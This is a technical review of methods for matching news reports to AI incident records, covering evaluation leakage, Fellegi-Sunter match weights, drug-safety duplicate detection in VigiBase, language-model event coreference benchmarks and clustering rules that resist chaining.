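Every report in this test already belonged to an incident in the database. The test therefore measures how well a model finds the right record when there is one. It doesn't measure whether the model can recognise a new event, because a ranking has a top three even when none of them is correct.

The 3,805 reports belonged to 815 incidents, so roughly one in five must have been the first report of its incident. In a set of 475 typical reports, about 100 would have had no existing record to match. An editor who accepted the top suggestion for each of these would merge them all into the wrong incidents. A minimum similarity score could prevent some of these errors, but *Automating AI Failure Tracking* does not test one.

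The test reports may also have been easier to match than new ones. The researchers do not say whether they kept all reports of an incident together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they split the reports at random, the chance that a test report from an incident with five reports had at least one of the other four in the training data was over 99%. For an incident with two reports, the chance was about 75%. *RiskNet* warns that similar reports of the same incident can leak information this way, and recommends splitting data by incident.

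Such a split partly reflects real use, because earlier reports of an incident are often available for training when a follow-up article reaches AIID. The 98.2% may be realistic for those articles but too high for incidents that first appeared after the model was trained.

A second kind of leakage is harder to avoid. The model matches a report with an incident's title and description, which editors may have written using that same report. If the incident has only one report, the test could amount to matching an article with its own summary. In daily use, the description exists before the new article arrives and may stress other details. A stricter test would use each incident's description as it stood before editors added the test report.

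The researchers also examined how the results changed as the training data grew. They put the training reports in date order and trained five models, the first on the oldest 571 reports and each later one on 571 more than the one before. They tested all five on the same set of reports.

| Training reports | Correct incident in top 3 | Correct incident in top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 571 | 92.1% | 97.5% |
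| 1,142 | 94.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,713 | 88.3% | 93.1% |
| 2,284 | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| 2,855 | 95.3% | 97.5% |

The researchers describe this as consistent improvement, but accuracy fell sharply at the third step, and the top-ten figure was the same at the end as at the start. The last model trained on as many reports as the full training set contains, yet its accuracy was 95.3%, well below the headline 98.2%. That is about 22 missed reports instead of 9. The paper does not explain the difference, so the headline figure may depend on details of the training.

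The model in the first row was trained on the oldest 571 reports, which probably covered well under half of the 815 incidents, and it still had a top-three accuracy of 92.1%. Leakage, in the form of familiarity with particular incidents, therefore can't account for most of its success. But the researchers ordered only the training data by date, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model trained on past reports would handle future ones.

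### Larger collections

*RiskNet* applies embedding search to 264,776 reports, far more than AIID holds. It runs two searches for each report. One compares full texts, and the other compares short summaries of the main details, such as who was involved, which AI system they used and what happened. The summaries leave out background that could make unrelated articles look similar. Each search returns the 150 closest reports, so a report has at most 300 candidates instead of 264,775.

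The researchers limited each search to 150 results because incidents in AIID and AIAAIC rarely have more than 40 or 50 reports, but a large news archive may contain many more articles about a famous event. The largest group in the finished dataset has 151 reports, one more than the limit. This may be a coincidence, or the limit may have cut off reports of some heavily covered incidents. *RiskNet* measures the accuracy of its later steps but does not report how many true matches the two searches missed.

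Copied articles can make such limits worse. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) compared rewritten versions of news articles with independent reports of the same events. Across several measures of meaning, the rewrites had median cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.98 with the original, and the independent reports 0.84 to 0.94. Independent reports score high enough that a search should find them, but copies tend to score slightly higher, so dozens of versions of one agency story could fill a list of 150 before an independent account appears.

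Removing copies first would free up space, and word overlap is better suited to that than embeddings. In the same study, a measure based on shared five-word sequences scored a real pair of articles from the same source higher than an independent pair about 90% of the time. Embeddings and cross-encoders did so 61% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Reports in different languages

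Reports of one event may also be in different languages. AIID's recent records from Kosovo came from the local press, and *RiskNet* contains many Chinese and English articles. Word overlap is of little use across languages unless the reports are translated first, so *CrossNews-UA* (2025) leaves simple word counts out of its cross-language comparison. The paper tests whether news articles in Ukrainian, Polish, Russian and English agree on who, where, when and what.

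Multilingual embedding models place texts in different languages in the same vector space, so a Chinese report can in principle be matched to an English one without translation. *RiskNet* uses one such model, BGE-M3, but doesn't report a separate score for pairs in different languages.

The closest evidence comes from research on finding existing fact-checks of a claim. *Word2winners at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) reports a success rate of 92% when the post and the fact-check were in the same language and 85% when they were not. The failure rate was therefore nearly twice as high across languages. The competition counted a search as successful if the top ten results included at least one relevant fact-check.

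Training on the task itself seems to narrow this gap. *Claim2Vec* (2026) trained a multilingual model to group claims that the same fact-check could answer, and the model outperformed 14 other multilingual models on three datasets. Groups that mixed languages improved the most. The gains may not fully carry over to incident reports, which are usually much longer than claims and describe events that can lead to lawsuits or public meetings. AIID could provide suitable training examples, because its editors have already grouped some foreign-language articles with English ones.

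## Scoring the agreement between two reports

A search only ranks candidates by similarity, so the next step is to compare each candidate pair detail by detail and decide how much each agreement or disagreement should count.

The usual way to score the agreement between two reports comes from *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969), which addresses how to recognise records in two files that represent the same person or event. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field, describes their method as the most widely used form of record linkage.

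### Match weights

For each field, the model uses the probability m that the field agrees when two records describe the same event, and the probability u that it agrees when they describe different events. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a record-linkage program, describes m as largely a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. In its examples, two records of the same person show the same date of birth 98% of the time, so m is 0.98 for that field. Two different people share a surname about once in 200 comparisons, so u is 0.005 for surname.

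The match weight depends on whether the field agrees:

weight for agreement = log2(m/u)

weight for disagreement = log2((1 − m)/(1 − u))

With logarithms to base 2, each point doubles the odds of a match and each negative point halves them. If agreement on a field is eight times as likely for a true match as for a non-match, agreement adds 3 points. If it is equally likely for both (m = u), the field adds no points whether the reports agree or disagree.

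Fellegi and Sunter add the weights of all the fields to get a total for the pair. Adding them is correct only if the fields are independent, so that an error in one field of a true match doesn't make errors in other fields more likely, and a chance agreement on one field of a non-match doesn't make other chance agreements more likely. A missing value gets a weight of zero, on the assumption that values go missing equally often in matches and non-matches.

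The total measures the evidence from the fields, but the probability of a match also depends on how likely a match was before the fields were compared. Splink's guide adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the total to get W, and the match probability is 2^W/(1 + 2^W). Fellegi and Sunter's rule compares the total with two thresholds and doesn't use prior odds.

### Two reports from an Amazon warehouse

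On 5 December 2018, a can of bear repellent burst in an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, and the fumes made dozens of workers ill. The AI Incident Database has 17 reports of this under Incident 2. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* prints two of them side by side. One has a headline about 54 workers being treated and mentions West Windsor, a nearby township. The other has a headline about 24 workers being sent to hospital and mentions Robbinsville. A program that took the number from the headline and the place from the text could record the reports as disagreeing on both.

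The probabilities in this table are illustrative, not estimates from AIID's data.

| Field | Result | m | u | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Agrees | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 6.5 |
| Date | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.005 | 190 | 7.6 |
| Object | Agrees | 0.9 | 0.002 | 450 | 8.8 |
| Place | Disagrees | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.20 | −2.3 |
| Number hurt | Disagrees | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.44 | −1.2 |
| Total | | | | about 691,000 | 19.4 |

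To set the prior odds, we can treat the second report as new and the first as representing its incident. AIID had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues counted them, so the odds that a new report belongs to any particular one are about 1 in 1,460, or −10.5 points. That leaves 8.9 points, or odds of about 473 to 1 and a match probability of 0.998. This prior assumes that the report belongs to an existing incident. About one report in five starts a new one, but allowing for that would subtract only 0.3 points.

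Suppose the new report is about a different injury at another Amazon warehouse, and the two reports agree only on the employer. The disagreements on date and object score −4.3 and −3.3, and the total, including the employer score, is about −4.6. After including the prior odds, the chance of a match is about 1 in 36,000.

The two disagreements in the first comparison came from extraction errors. Both reports mention 54 workers in the text. Ambulances took 24 to hospital and emergency crews treated another 30 at the scene. West Windsor appears because its health department cleared the warehouse for re-entry. A program that had extracted these details correctly would have scored agreement on both fields, for a total of 31.8.

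The model reached the right answer despite the extraction errors because the other three fields agreed strongly. If neither report had named the object, the total would have been 10.6 and the match probability only about 51%.

### Estimating m and u

If somebody has sorted a sample of pairs into matches and non-matches, m and u are the shares of matches and non-matches, respectively, in which a field agrees. Such samples are often unavailable, so Fellegi and Sunter proposed two other methods. One calculates m and u from how common each value is and how often clerks make mistakes. The other uses only the records to be linked.

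With three fields, the second method calculates the share of all pairs that agree on each field, on each combination of two fields and on all three. These seven shares give seven equations with seven unknowns, which are m and u for each field and the number of true matches. Fellegi and Sunter warn that the estimates can vary widely when the files are small and that dependence between the fields can seriously distort them.

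Expectation-maximisation (EM) has since become the standard method, according to *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019). *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* (2020) explains that EM starts with guesses for m and u. It uses them to calculate each pair's match probability, then uses those probabilities to recalculate m and u. It repeats these two steps until the values stop changing.

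In one round with invented numbers, a program compares the company, date and object in 1,000 candidate pairs. The round starts with guesses that 10% of the pairs match and that every field has an m of 0.9 and a u of 0.1.

| Fields that agree | Pairs | Match probability | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 60 | 98.8% | 59.3 |
| Date and object only | 40 | 50% | 20.0 |
| Company and date only | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
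| Company and object only | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| One field only (80 pairs for each) | 240 | 1.2% | 2.9 |
| None | 640 | 0.02% | 0.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 92.3 |

The expected number of matches is now 92.3, and the company agrees in about 70.2 of them. The new m for the company is therefore 70.2/92.3, or 0.76. For the date and the object it is 0.92. Many pairs that agree on date and object disagree on the company, which suggests that reports of the same event often name different companies, such as Instagram and Meta. After recalculating u as well, the program would subtract 1.9 points instead of 3.2 for a disagreement on the company.

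EM can fail when true matches are a tiny share of the pairs. If AIID's 3,805 reports were spread evenly over its 815 incidents, only about one pair in a thousand would be a match. The share would be higher if a few incidents had most of the reports. Practitioners had expected serious problems when the share was below about 5%. *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (2019) found, in simulations with about a billion pairs, that EM can work with a much smaller share as long as the share is known in advance and the fields are independent. Blocking also helps because it removes mostly non-matches.

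AIID may not need EM, because its editors have already grouped thousands of reports. A program could treat pairs of reports from the same record as matches and count how often each field agrees. These probabilities would reflect the editors' rules as well as the quality of the reports. For example, publication dates would have a low m because AIID puts reports of a lawsuit years later in the same record as reports of the original event.

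### Why rare values count for more

Fellegi and Sunter give each value its own weight, so agreement on a company that appears once in the database counts for more than agreement on a frequently named one such as Waymo. If a value has the same share p of the records in both files, the error rates in their formulas cancel and agreement on it is worth log2(1/p). Agreement on a company named in a quarter of the records is worth 2 points, while agreement on one named in one record in a thousand is worth about 10.

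A match on a rare value should count for more than a match on a common one, because two unrelated reports are more likely to share a common value by chance. In the warehouse example, a match on "bear repellent" is much stronger evidence than a match on "Amazon", and stronger than a match on a broader term such as "chemical". A program that reduces every object to a few general categories loses this evidence.

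The share p depends on the set of records used to calculate it. Waymo may be fairly rare in a database of all AI incidents but common among reports of driverless taxis in Austin. If a search has already selected those reports, p should be Waymo's share of them.

### Where AI incidents strain the model

*Dependent fields.* According to Wired's *Amazon Has a History of Bear Repellent Accidents* (2018), a robot had already run over a can of bear repellent at an Amazon warehouse in Haslet, Texas, in 2015. Earlier in 2018, a can had also ruptured at an Amazon warehouse in Indiana, where a worker said somebody had dropped it.

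With the same illustrative values, the Texas accident gets 6.5 points for the employer and 8.8 for the object, and loses 4.3 for the date and 2.3 for the place. Wired doesn't say how many people the accident hurt, so that field adds nothing. The total is 8.7, which combined with the prior odds gives a match probability of 22%, far too high for accidents three years apart in different states.

The mistake comes from treating the employer and the object as independent. Amazon's warehouses stock almost every kind of product, so two unrelated accidents there are more likely to both involve bear repellent than two unrelated incidents in general. If u for the object were 0.02 among Amazon accidents instead of 0.002, the probability would fall to about 3%. Dates that differ by three years should also count against a match much more than dates that differ by a day, but a simple comparison treats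 them alike.

Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage was quite robust to dependence between fields if the files contained enough identifying information. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* warns that correlation is a particular problem when it is high across all the fields. AI incident reports can come close to that, because the company, the product, the type of harm and sometimes the city tend to go together. Estimating the probabilities with EM could worsen the problem, because EM divides pairs into two groups with different patterns of agreement. With fields like these, it might separate pairs about the same company from all the others, rather than matches from non-matches. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) lists later methods that test for dependence or build it into the model.

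Two of the 17 reports in Incident 2 begin with the same text, and others reuse each other's reporting. For example, Fox Business' *Amazon bear repellent accident this week wasn't its first* (2018) reuses Wired's account of the earlier accidents. Copying can also spread errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *24 Amazon employees hospitalized after warehouse robot discharges bear repellent* retells an ABC News story and repeats the misspelling "Capsaican". It also wrongly dates the accident to 6 December, an error that any outlet relying on it could repeat.

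Copying makes it easier to recognise that two articles describe the same event, since a shared misspelling is excellent evidence of a common source. But a sample full of copies inflates the estimate of m. Suppose independent reports of the same event agree on the number hurt 60% of the time, but half of the matching pairs in the sample are copies that always agree. The estimated m would be 0.8, and a disagreement would lower the score by 2.2 points instead of 1.2. Independent reports, which add the most information, would become harder to link. Removing near-identical copies before estimating m would reduce this problem.

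The name of the AI system should be one of the most useful fields, but reports often leave it out. In Incident 2, some reports mention a "robot" and others an "automated machine", and AIID's classification lists the physical system as unknown or unclear. A blank field adds no points to the score, so the program has to rely on the date, place and other details that could belong to any accident.

Reported facts can change. On the afternoon of the accident, Fortune (2018) reported that the can had fallen off a shelf, but other articles in the AIID record blame a robot. A program that compared causes would count this as a disagreement. However, a database that accepts only articles about AI could reject Fortune's account before scoring it.

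The reports also differed on how many injured workers had gone to hospital. Some said at least 17, and others said 24. A simple comparison gives this difference the same weight as one between 17 and 5,000. "At least 17" is also consistent with 24, so a better rule would treat it as a lower limit instead of an exact number.

### The hit-miss model in drug safety

The most extensive tests of this kind of scoring come from VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects of drugs and vaccines. It had 44 million reports in January 2026. A doctor, a patient and a drug company can all report the same case, and follow-up reports may arrive without a link to the original. Countries remove names before sharing their reports, so a program has to match reports using other details.

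Norén (2005), in *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data*, includes work with Orre and Bate on the method that became vigiMatch, VigiBase's duplicate detector. Their hit-miss model assumes that each record tries to capture a true but unobserved value. The record may contain the true value (a hit), a random value drawn from the overall distribution (a miss), or nothing (a blank). The weights follow from the probabilities of these outcomes:

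weight for a match = log2(1 − c(1 − β)/(1 − b)²) − log2(β)

weight for a mismatch = log2(c) − 2 × log2(1 − b)

weight for a blank = 0

Here β is the value's share of the filled-in records, b is the share of blanks, and c increases with the share of misses. With no misses, the weight for a match reduces to log2(1/β), which agrees with Fellegi and Sunter's rule for rare values. Most of these numbers come from the database, and only the error rates require known duplicates. This was useful because Norén had just 38 groups of them.

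The fitted weights show how much the value of agreement can vary within one field.

| Field | Highest weight for a match | Lowest weight for a match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 18.45 (Iceland) | 1.03 (United States) | −3.80 |
| Sex | 1.22 (male) | 0.68 (female) | −3.22 |
| Drug | 21.23 (several rare drugs) | 4.77 (aspirin) | −2.30 |
| Reaction | 20.14 (several rare reactions) | 2.77 (rash) | −0.68 |

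A mismatch between two drug reports on the patient's reaction lowers the score only slightly, because doctors often describe the same symptoms with different terms. A mismatch on the cause of an AI incident might deserve a similarly small penalty, since reporters can describe the same failure differently or revise their accounts.

Norén also changed how the model handles numbers and correlated fields. Ages and dates that differ slightly can still count in favour of a match. Dates up to 107 days apart get a positive weight, though an exact match gets much more, about 12 points. For drugs and reactions that often appear together, the model subtracts the part of the second match's weight that the first match already predicts.

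The same correction could help with AI incidents. Suppose 10% of incident records name ChatGPT, but 80% of those that name OpenAI also name ChatGPT. If two reports already agree on OpenAI, agreement on ChatGPT should add about 0.3 points instead of 3.3, because the correction subtracts log2(0.8/0.1), which is 3.

In one test, Norén took a report from each of the 38 groups and searched all of VigiBase for its known duplicate. The duplicate ranked first in 36 of the searches. A harder test used 1,559 reports from Norway, where the national centre had identified 19 duplicate pairs. The model flagged 17 pairs, including 12 of the 19, for a recall of 63% and a precision of 71%.

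The list was incomplete. The highest-scoring pair was not on it and was not an obvious duplicate, because none of the reactions matched and the dates were ten days apart. But six of the seven drugs matched, and the Norwegian centre confirmed that two doctors at the same hospital had reported the same case. Counting this pair as a duplicate raised the precision to at least 76%.

Three of the other flagged pairs were definitely not duplicates. They came from one dentist who had reported the same reaction to the same drug in different patients, all with the same date. Most of the missed duplicates contained too little information, and Norén argues that no method could have found them in anonymised data without producing an unmanageable number of false leads.

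### How common duplicates are

*Performance of Probabilistic Method to Detect Duplicate Individual Case Safety Reports* (Tregunno, Fink and colleagues, 2014) applied vigiMatch to 3.7 million VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010. vigiMatch flagged 2.5% as suspected duplicates. The rate was 11% for reports from published literature, 5.2% for reports of deaths and 0.5% for reports from consumers and other people outside the health professions.

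The 2.5% is a share of the 1.9 million reports with enough information to compare. To select them, vigiMatch scored each report against itself and left out those for which even a perfect match would fall below the threshold. The 49% of reports it left out may contain duplicates that nobody could recognise from the available fields.

National centres checked samples or complete lists of the suspected duplicates from three countries and judged 86% of the British, 64% of the Danish and 33% of the Spanish ones to be confirmed or likely duplicates. Tregunno and colleagues suggest that Spain's figure was low because its regional centres had already removed many duplicates. Two reports with the same score are less likely to be duplicates in a cleaner database, because the prior odds are lower.

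Less than 10% of the suspected duplicates in each country were completely unrelated. Most false positives had some connection, such as two reactions in the same patient, two patients in the same study or several reports from one doctor.

Other estimates are much higher. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) cites a duplication rate of 66% to 87% for literature reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's database in early 2021. The paper attributes nearly all of this duplication to drug companies' legal duty to report published cases, which leads several companies to submit the same case.

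*Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) used nearly exact matching instead of weights. This reduced VigiBase by 7%, from 42.4 million reports to 39.5 million, and the American database by 23%, from 26.3 million to 20.3 million. The matching rule counted a field left blank in both reports as a match, whereas the hit-miss model gives it no weight. Two brief reports about different patients could therefore look like duplicates, so some of the reduction may come from false merges. The growth of electronic reporting since 2010 may also explain part of the difference from the earlier 2.5%.

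### VigiBase's new model

In October 2026, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues published a successor to vigiMatch in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*. The older version measured how rare a drug or reaction was worldwide, and in routine use it produced many false matches in countries with unusual reporting patterns, a fault the successor was meant to fix.

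A drug used in one country's health campaign may be rare worldwide but common there. Two unrelated reports from the campaign would get a high score for sharing the drug. If the country sent few reports, the pair could get another high score for sharing the country. The weight for Iceland, for example, was 18.45. The new model uses each country's own rates for drugs and reactions, and it no longer scores the country.

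It processes a pair of reports in four steps:

1. It considers the pair only if the reports share at least one drug and one broad class of reaction.
2. It compares the patient's age and sex, the drugs and reactions, the date when the reaction began and all other dates, including those in the written description. It also checks whether one report cites the other's identification number.
3. It multiplies each result by a learned weight, adds them up and compares the sum with a cut-off.
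4. It rejects the pair if age, sex and the full set of dates together count against a match, however well the drugs and reactions agree.

The learned weights come from a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates labelled duplicates from non-duplicates. Barrett and colleagues trained one for drugs and another for vaccines, using part of a set of 1,817 labelled pairs and millions of random pairs. The older version added its weights on the assumption that most fields were independent. The new one can give less weight to a field that mostly repeats information from another.

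The patient's outcome was dropped from the comparison. Two copies of the same report should agree on it, but a follow-up is often filed because the outcome has changed. The number of people hurt in an AI incident has the same weakness, since it can also change between the first report and a follow-up.

To measure precision, the researchers ran random pairs through each model until it had flagged 100, and a doctor judged them. To measure recall, they used separate sets of known duplicates, most of them from regulators in four countries.

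| Measure | Older model, drugs | New model, drugs | New model, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Recall across test sets | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |
| True duplicates found per billion random pairs | 1.85 | 2.63 | 28.75 |

VigiBase's operators had stopped using the older model on vaccine reports because it produced frequent false positives, so there is no older figure for vaccines. With only 100 pairs per model, the precision figures for drugs have a margin of about ten percentage points either way, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The evidence on recall is stronger because the new model did better on every set of drug reports. Some of those sets contained many reports that cited each other's numbers, which would favour the new model, but it still did better when the researchers disabled the feature that used those numbers.

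The difference was largest in two African countries. In one, with 19,042 reports, the older model flagged 42,933 pairs. The doctor checked 15 of them and found no duplicates. The new model flagged 409 pairs, and 6 of the 15 checked were real duplicates. In the other country, flagged pairs fell from 1,969 to 137, and real duplicates in a sample of 15 rose from 0 to 13. The new model did slightly worse in a European country, where 6 of 15 pairs were real duplicates, compared with 8 for the older model. These samples are small, but removing everything the older model flagged would have eliminated 30% of the first African country's reports, probably mostly by mistake.

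### Applying this to AI incidents

Some lessons from VigiBase should apply to AI incident reports. Its operators found that using one set of frequencies for the whole world caused false matches, and using a single frequency for Waymo across AIID could do the same in cities where Waymo runs most of the driverless taxis. VigiBase also has separate models for drugs and vaccines. Different kinds of AI incident, such as robotaxi crashes and chatbot cases, may likewise need separate models, because a match on location is stronger evidence for some kinds than for others.

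Scoring a report against itself could also help identify reports with too little information for a confident match. An article that says only that "a chatbot" gave someone harmful advice may be one of these, and an editor could set it aside instead of comparing it with hundreds of records.

The duplicate rates for drug reports do not apply to AI incident reports. VigiBase aims to have one report per case, so a second report is an exception. AIID deliberately collects many reports of each event, so about four in five of its reports are additions to an incident that already has one. The 11% rate for published literature is more comparable to what happens when several AI databases each create a record from the same news story, but it still depends on the rules of drug reporting.

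The prior odds differ even more. The new model found 2.63 true duplicates per billion random pairs of drug reports. If those were all the duplicates, a pair would need about 28 points of evidence to have a 50% chance of being a match. In AIID, where about one pair in a thousand is a match, 10 points would be enough. A threshold copied from VigiBase would therefore miss many true matches among AI incidents.

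Drug reports are also much easier to compare because they use standard codes for drugs and reactions and usually concern one patient. Most details of an AI incident are in the text of an article, and Splink's developers say the program is not designed for a single field of free text. Someone first has to extract the company, place and other details, and the confusion over West Windsor shows how an extraction error can make two reports that agree appear to disagree.

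AIID is also too small to measure how rare many values are. A company that appears in one of 815 incidents gets at most 9.7 points from the rule for rare values, and a company that has never appeared has no measured frequency. VigiBase had more than 3 million reports in 2005, enough to support weights above 20.

Both kinds of database also have trouble with reports that are related but describe different events, such as those about the dentist's patients or the bear repellent accidents in New Jersey and Texas. The model only compares the possibility that two reports describe the same event with the possibility that they are unrelated, so these pairs can score highly because they have a lot in common. Barrett and colleagues suggest passing the flagged pairs to a second model, possibly a large language model, to separate true duplicates from related cases. This would be practical because the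 slower model would only have to process the few pairs that the first one had flagged.

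## Comparing news stories and grouping them into incidents

Calculating match weights requires details in separate fields, and news stories sometimes only imply those details. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two articles about an attack in the Philippines. One says it happened "on Sunday" in Barangay Palampas, and the other says 20 February in Barangay Palampas, San Carlos City. The dates agree, because 20 February 2022 was a Sunday, but a program needs the first article's publication date and a calendar to establish that.

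Language models can compare two accounts as a whole, without separate fields. The system then needs a rule for turning decisions about pairs into incident records. A record with 20 articles contains 190 pairs, and the decisions about them may contradict each other. A poor rule can ruin the results of a fairly good model.

### Event coreference

Cross-document event coreference is the task of deciding whether passages in different texts mention the same event. A mention is usually a word or short phrase, such as "blocked" or "the delay". *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (2025) sorts earlier methods into several families, including methods that compare pairs of mentions with a cross-encoder, methods that add information about how each document is structured, and methods that use a large language model to train a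 smaller one.

Matching incident reports is a slightly different task, because an article usually mentions several events. The first Axios story about Austin mentions a mass shooting, an ambulance on its way there and a Waymo stopped across a street. An article about the gunman could describe the same shooting without mentioning any AI system. Two reports belong in the same incident record only if they describe the same event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

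A program can compare two reports' main details or give both texts to a language model. In *RiskNet*, a language model first extracts seven categories, such as the type of harm, and ten short descriptions from each report. A small model, trained on pairs from AIID and AIAAIC, then compares these details. For every matching pair, the training data included three non-matching pairs that the search had ranked highly, so the small model had to learn to separate similar events.

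Gu and colleagues gave a language model two articles and asked whether they "describe the same incident", without defining what counts as one incident. Allmendinger and colleagues gave more guidance on this, for example by telling the model that a later lawsuit belongs to the original incident.

### How accurate the pair decisions are

*From Single- to Cross-Document* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on Chinese news. In one part of the test, the models had to decide whether two event mentions referred to the same event. In 300 questions the mentions came from the same article, and in another 300 they came from different articles. The table shows the share of these questions that each of six models answered correctly.

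| Model | Same article | Different articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 90.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 93.0% | 74.0% |

All 12 models did worse when the mentions were in different articles. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because articles can describe the same event from different perspectives. Extra background articles did not reliably help. They lowered Gemini-3-Pro's score from 91% to 89% with one retrieval system and to 85% with another, but raised Qwen3-Max's from 77% to 79%.

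The researchers favoured pairs that GPT-4o had got wrong, which made the questions harder than average in one respect. But they looked for matches only between articles published within a month of each other, so the test provides little evidence of how well models match follow-up stories such as the one about Austin's public meeting. The models tested are also about a year old.

Gu and colleagues tested whole groups of articles instead of separate questions. They used material from the Global Terrorism Database, whose staff group news articles by attack much as AIID's editors group them by incident. Experts sorted 500 articles from February 2022 into 371 groups, and the researchers compared these with the groups that several automatic methods produced.

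| Method | Precision | Recall | Groups identical to the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 19% | 9% | 12 |
| Embeddings | 89% | 51% | 66 |
| Comparison with group summaries | 36% | 45% | 85 |
| GPT-4o mini, whole articles | 36% | 35% | 105 |
| GPT-4o mini, articles split by event | 65% | 66% | 203 |

Splitting the articles nearly doubled the language model's precision and recall. Many articles were digests of several attacks, and the model made more mistakes when it compared them whole. The experts' groups averaged 2.95 articles, so each of the 500 articles belonged to about two groups on average. AI incident reports probably include fewer digests, in which case splitting them would help less.

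The best method reproduced only 55% of the experts' groups. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024, though Gu and colleagues found no significant advantage for the larger models they tried at the time.

Matching is difficult partly because reports of the same incident can disagree. In one case, an early report gave the number of injured as five and a later one as at least eight. Gu and colleagues discuss this as a problem for extracting casualty figures, but it could also lead a model to treat the two reports as describing different incidents.

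*RiskNet* shows the opposite error, in which a model treats similar events as the same one. On 244,489 test pairs, its model found 82.2% of the true matches, but only 50.6% of the links it made were correct. About 3.8% of the pairs were true matches, so even a low error rate on the rest produced thousands of wrong links.

The same arithmetic applies to better models. GPT-5.2-Pro was wrong on 3.6% of the questions about different articles. If a model made errors at that rate on the matches and non-matches in *RiskNet*'s test, about half of its links would still be wrong, because the test has 25 times as many non-matches as matches. Its precision could be higher in practice, since many of those non-matches may be easier than the questions Wen and colleagues chose.

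### How one wrong link joins two events

If report A matches report B and B matches C, then A and C should also match, because all three would describe one event. But the program may have rejected the match between A and C, or never compared them. The simplest way to form groups is transitive closure, which puts two reports together whenever a chain of matches connects them. *TransClean* (De Meer Pardo and Braschler, 2025) calls a pair connected only through other reports a transitive match.

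Suppose report A describes the Waymo that blocked the ambulance in Austin, and report C describes the Waymo that delayed crews at the explosion in Dallas. Report B is a feature about driverless taxis and emergency services that covers both events. After including the prior odds, a program scores the pairs as follows.

| Pair | Odds of a match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 to 1 | +2 |
| B and C | 2 to 1 | +1 |
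| A and C | 1 to 16 | −4 |

The program links report A to report B, and B to report C, because each pair is more likely than not to describe the same event. Transitive closure then puts all three reports in one group, even though the odds are 16 to 1 against A and C describing the same event.

The damage is greater when the reports already belong to groups. If the database had 20 reports about Austin and 10 about Dallas, adding B would create 200 wrong links between the two cities. A mistaken link between one Austin report and one Dallas report would have the same effect, even without a composite report.

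In *RiskNet*'s early experiments with closure, one group grew to more than 260,000 of the 264,776 reports. Later test results help explain this. The model made about 7,390 wrong links in a test set with 351 incidents, and 350 suitably placed links are enough to join 351 groups into one.

Closure can work tolerably if the links are accurate enough. The embedding method that Gu and colleagues tested added an article to a group if it was similar enough to any one member, so it could also chain articles together. Its precision was still 89%, because the similarity threshold was high and the collection had only 500 articles. The high threshold also reduced recall, to 51%.

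### Rules that resist chaining

*RiskNet* used a much stricter rule called complete link, under which a report can join a group only if it matches every report already in it. In the example, C can't join A and B because it doesn't match A. A less strict version would require a match with more than half of the group.

*RiskNet*'s test figures give a rough idea of the difference. The model recognised 82.2% of true matches and wrongly linked about 3.1% of the other pairs. If its errors were independent, a new report compared with a group of five would have these chances of joining it:

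| Rule | Group for the same event | Group for a different event |
|---|---|---|
| Match at least one member | 99.98% | 15% |
| Match more than half | 96% | 0.03% |
| Match every member | 38% | Almost zero |

The errors won't be fully independent. A report with the wrong company name may fail to match several reports in its group, and a model that confuses two robot crashes once may do so every time. But the calculation helps explain why complete link produced 476 groups for the 351 incidents in *RiskNet*'s test. It also suggests that a majority rule would be a better compromise, although *RiskNet* gives results only for complete link. None of these rules protects a group with a single report, because one wrong link is enough to add an unrelated report to it.

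A program can also compare a new report with the group as a whole. One way is to average the report's scores with each member. In the example, C would average −1.5 with A and B, so it would stay out. In the group-summary method that Gu and colleagues tested, a language model summarizes each group. The method then assigns every article to the group with the closest summary and repeats the process as the groups change.

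This cost less than a third as much as having the language model compare whole articles in pairs. However, the researchers set the method to form 371 groups, the number the experts had found, and nobody running an incident database knows that number in advance. Summaries can also include misleading background. One of the researchers' summaries, about an attack in Panjgur, Pakistan, mentions earlier attacks in Karachi and Gwadar, so it might be matched with articles about those attacks.

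Correlation clustering considers all the pairs at once. For each possible grouping, it adds up the scores of the pairs that would be together, then chooses the grouping with the highest total. Three reports can be grouped in five ways.

| Grouping | Scores included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C together | 2 + 1 − 4 | −1 |
| A with B, C alone | 2 | 2 |
| B with C, A alone | 1 | 1 |
| A with C, B alone | −4 | −4 |
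| All separate | None | 0 |

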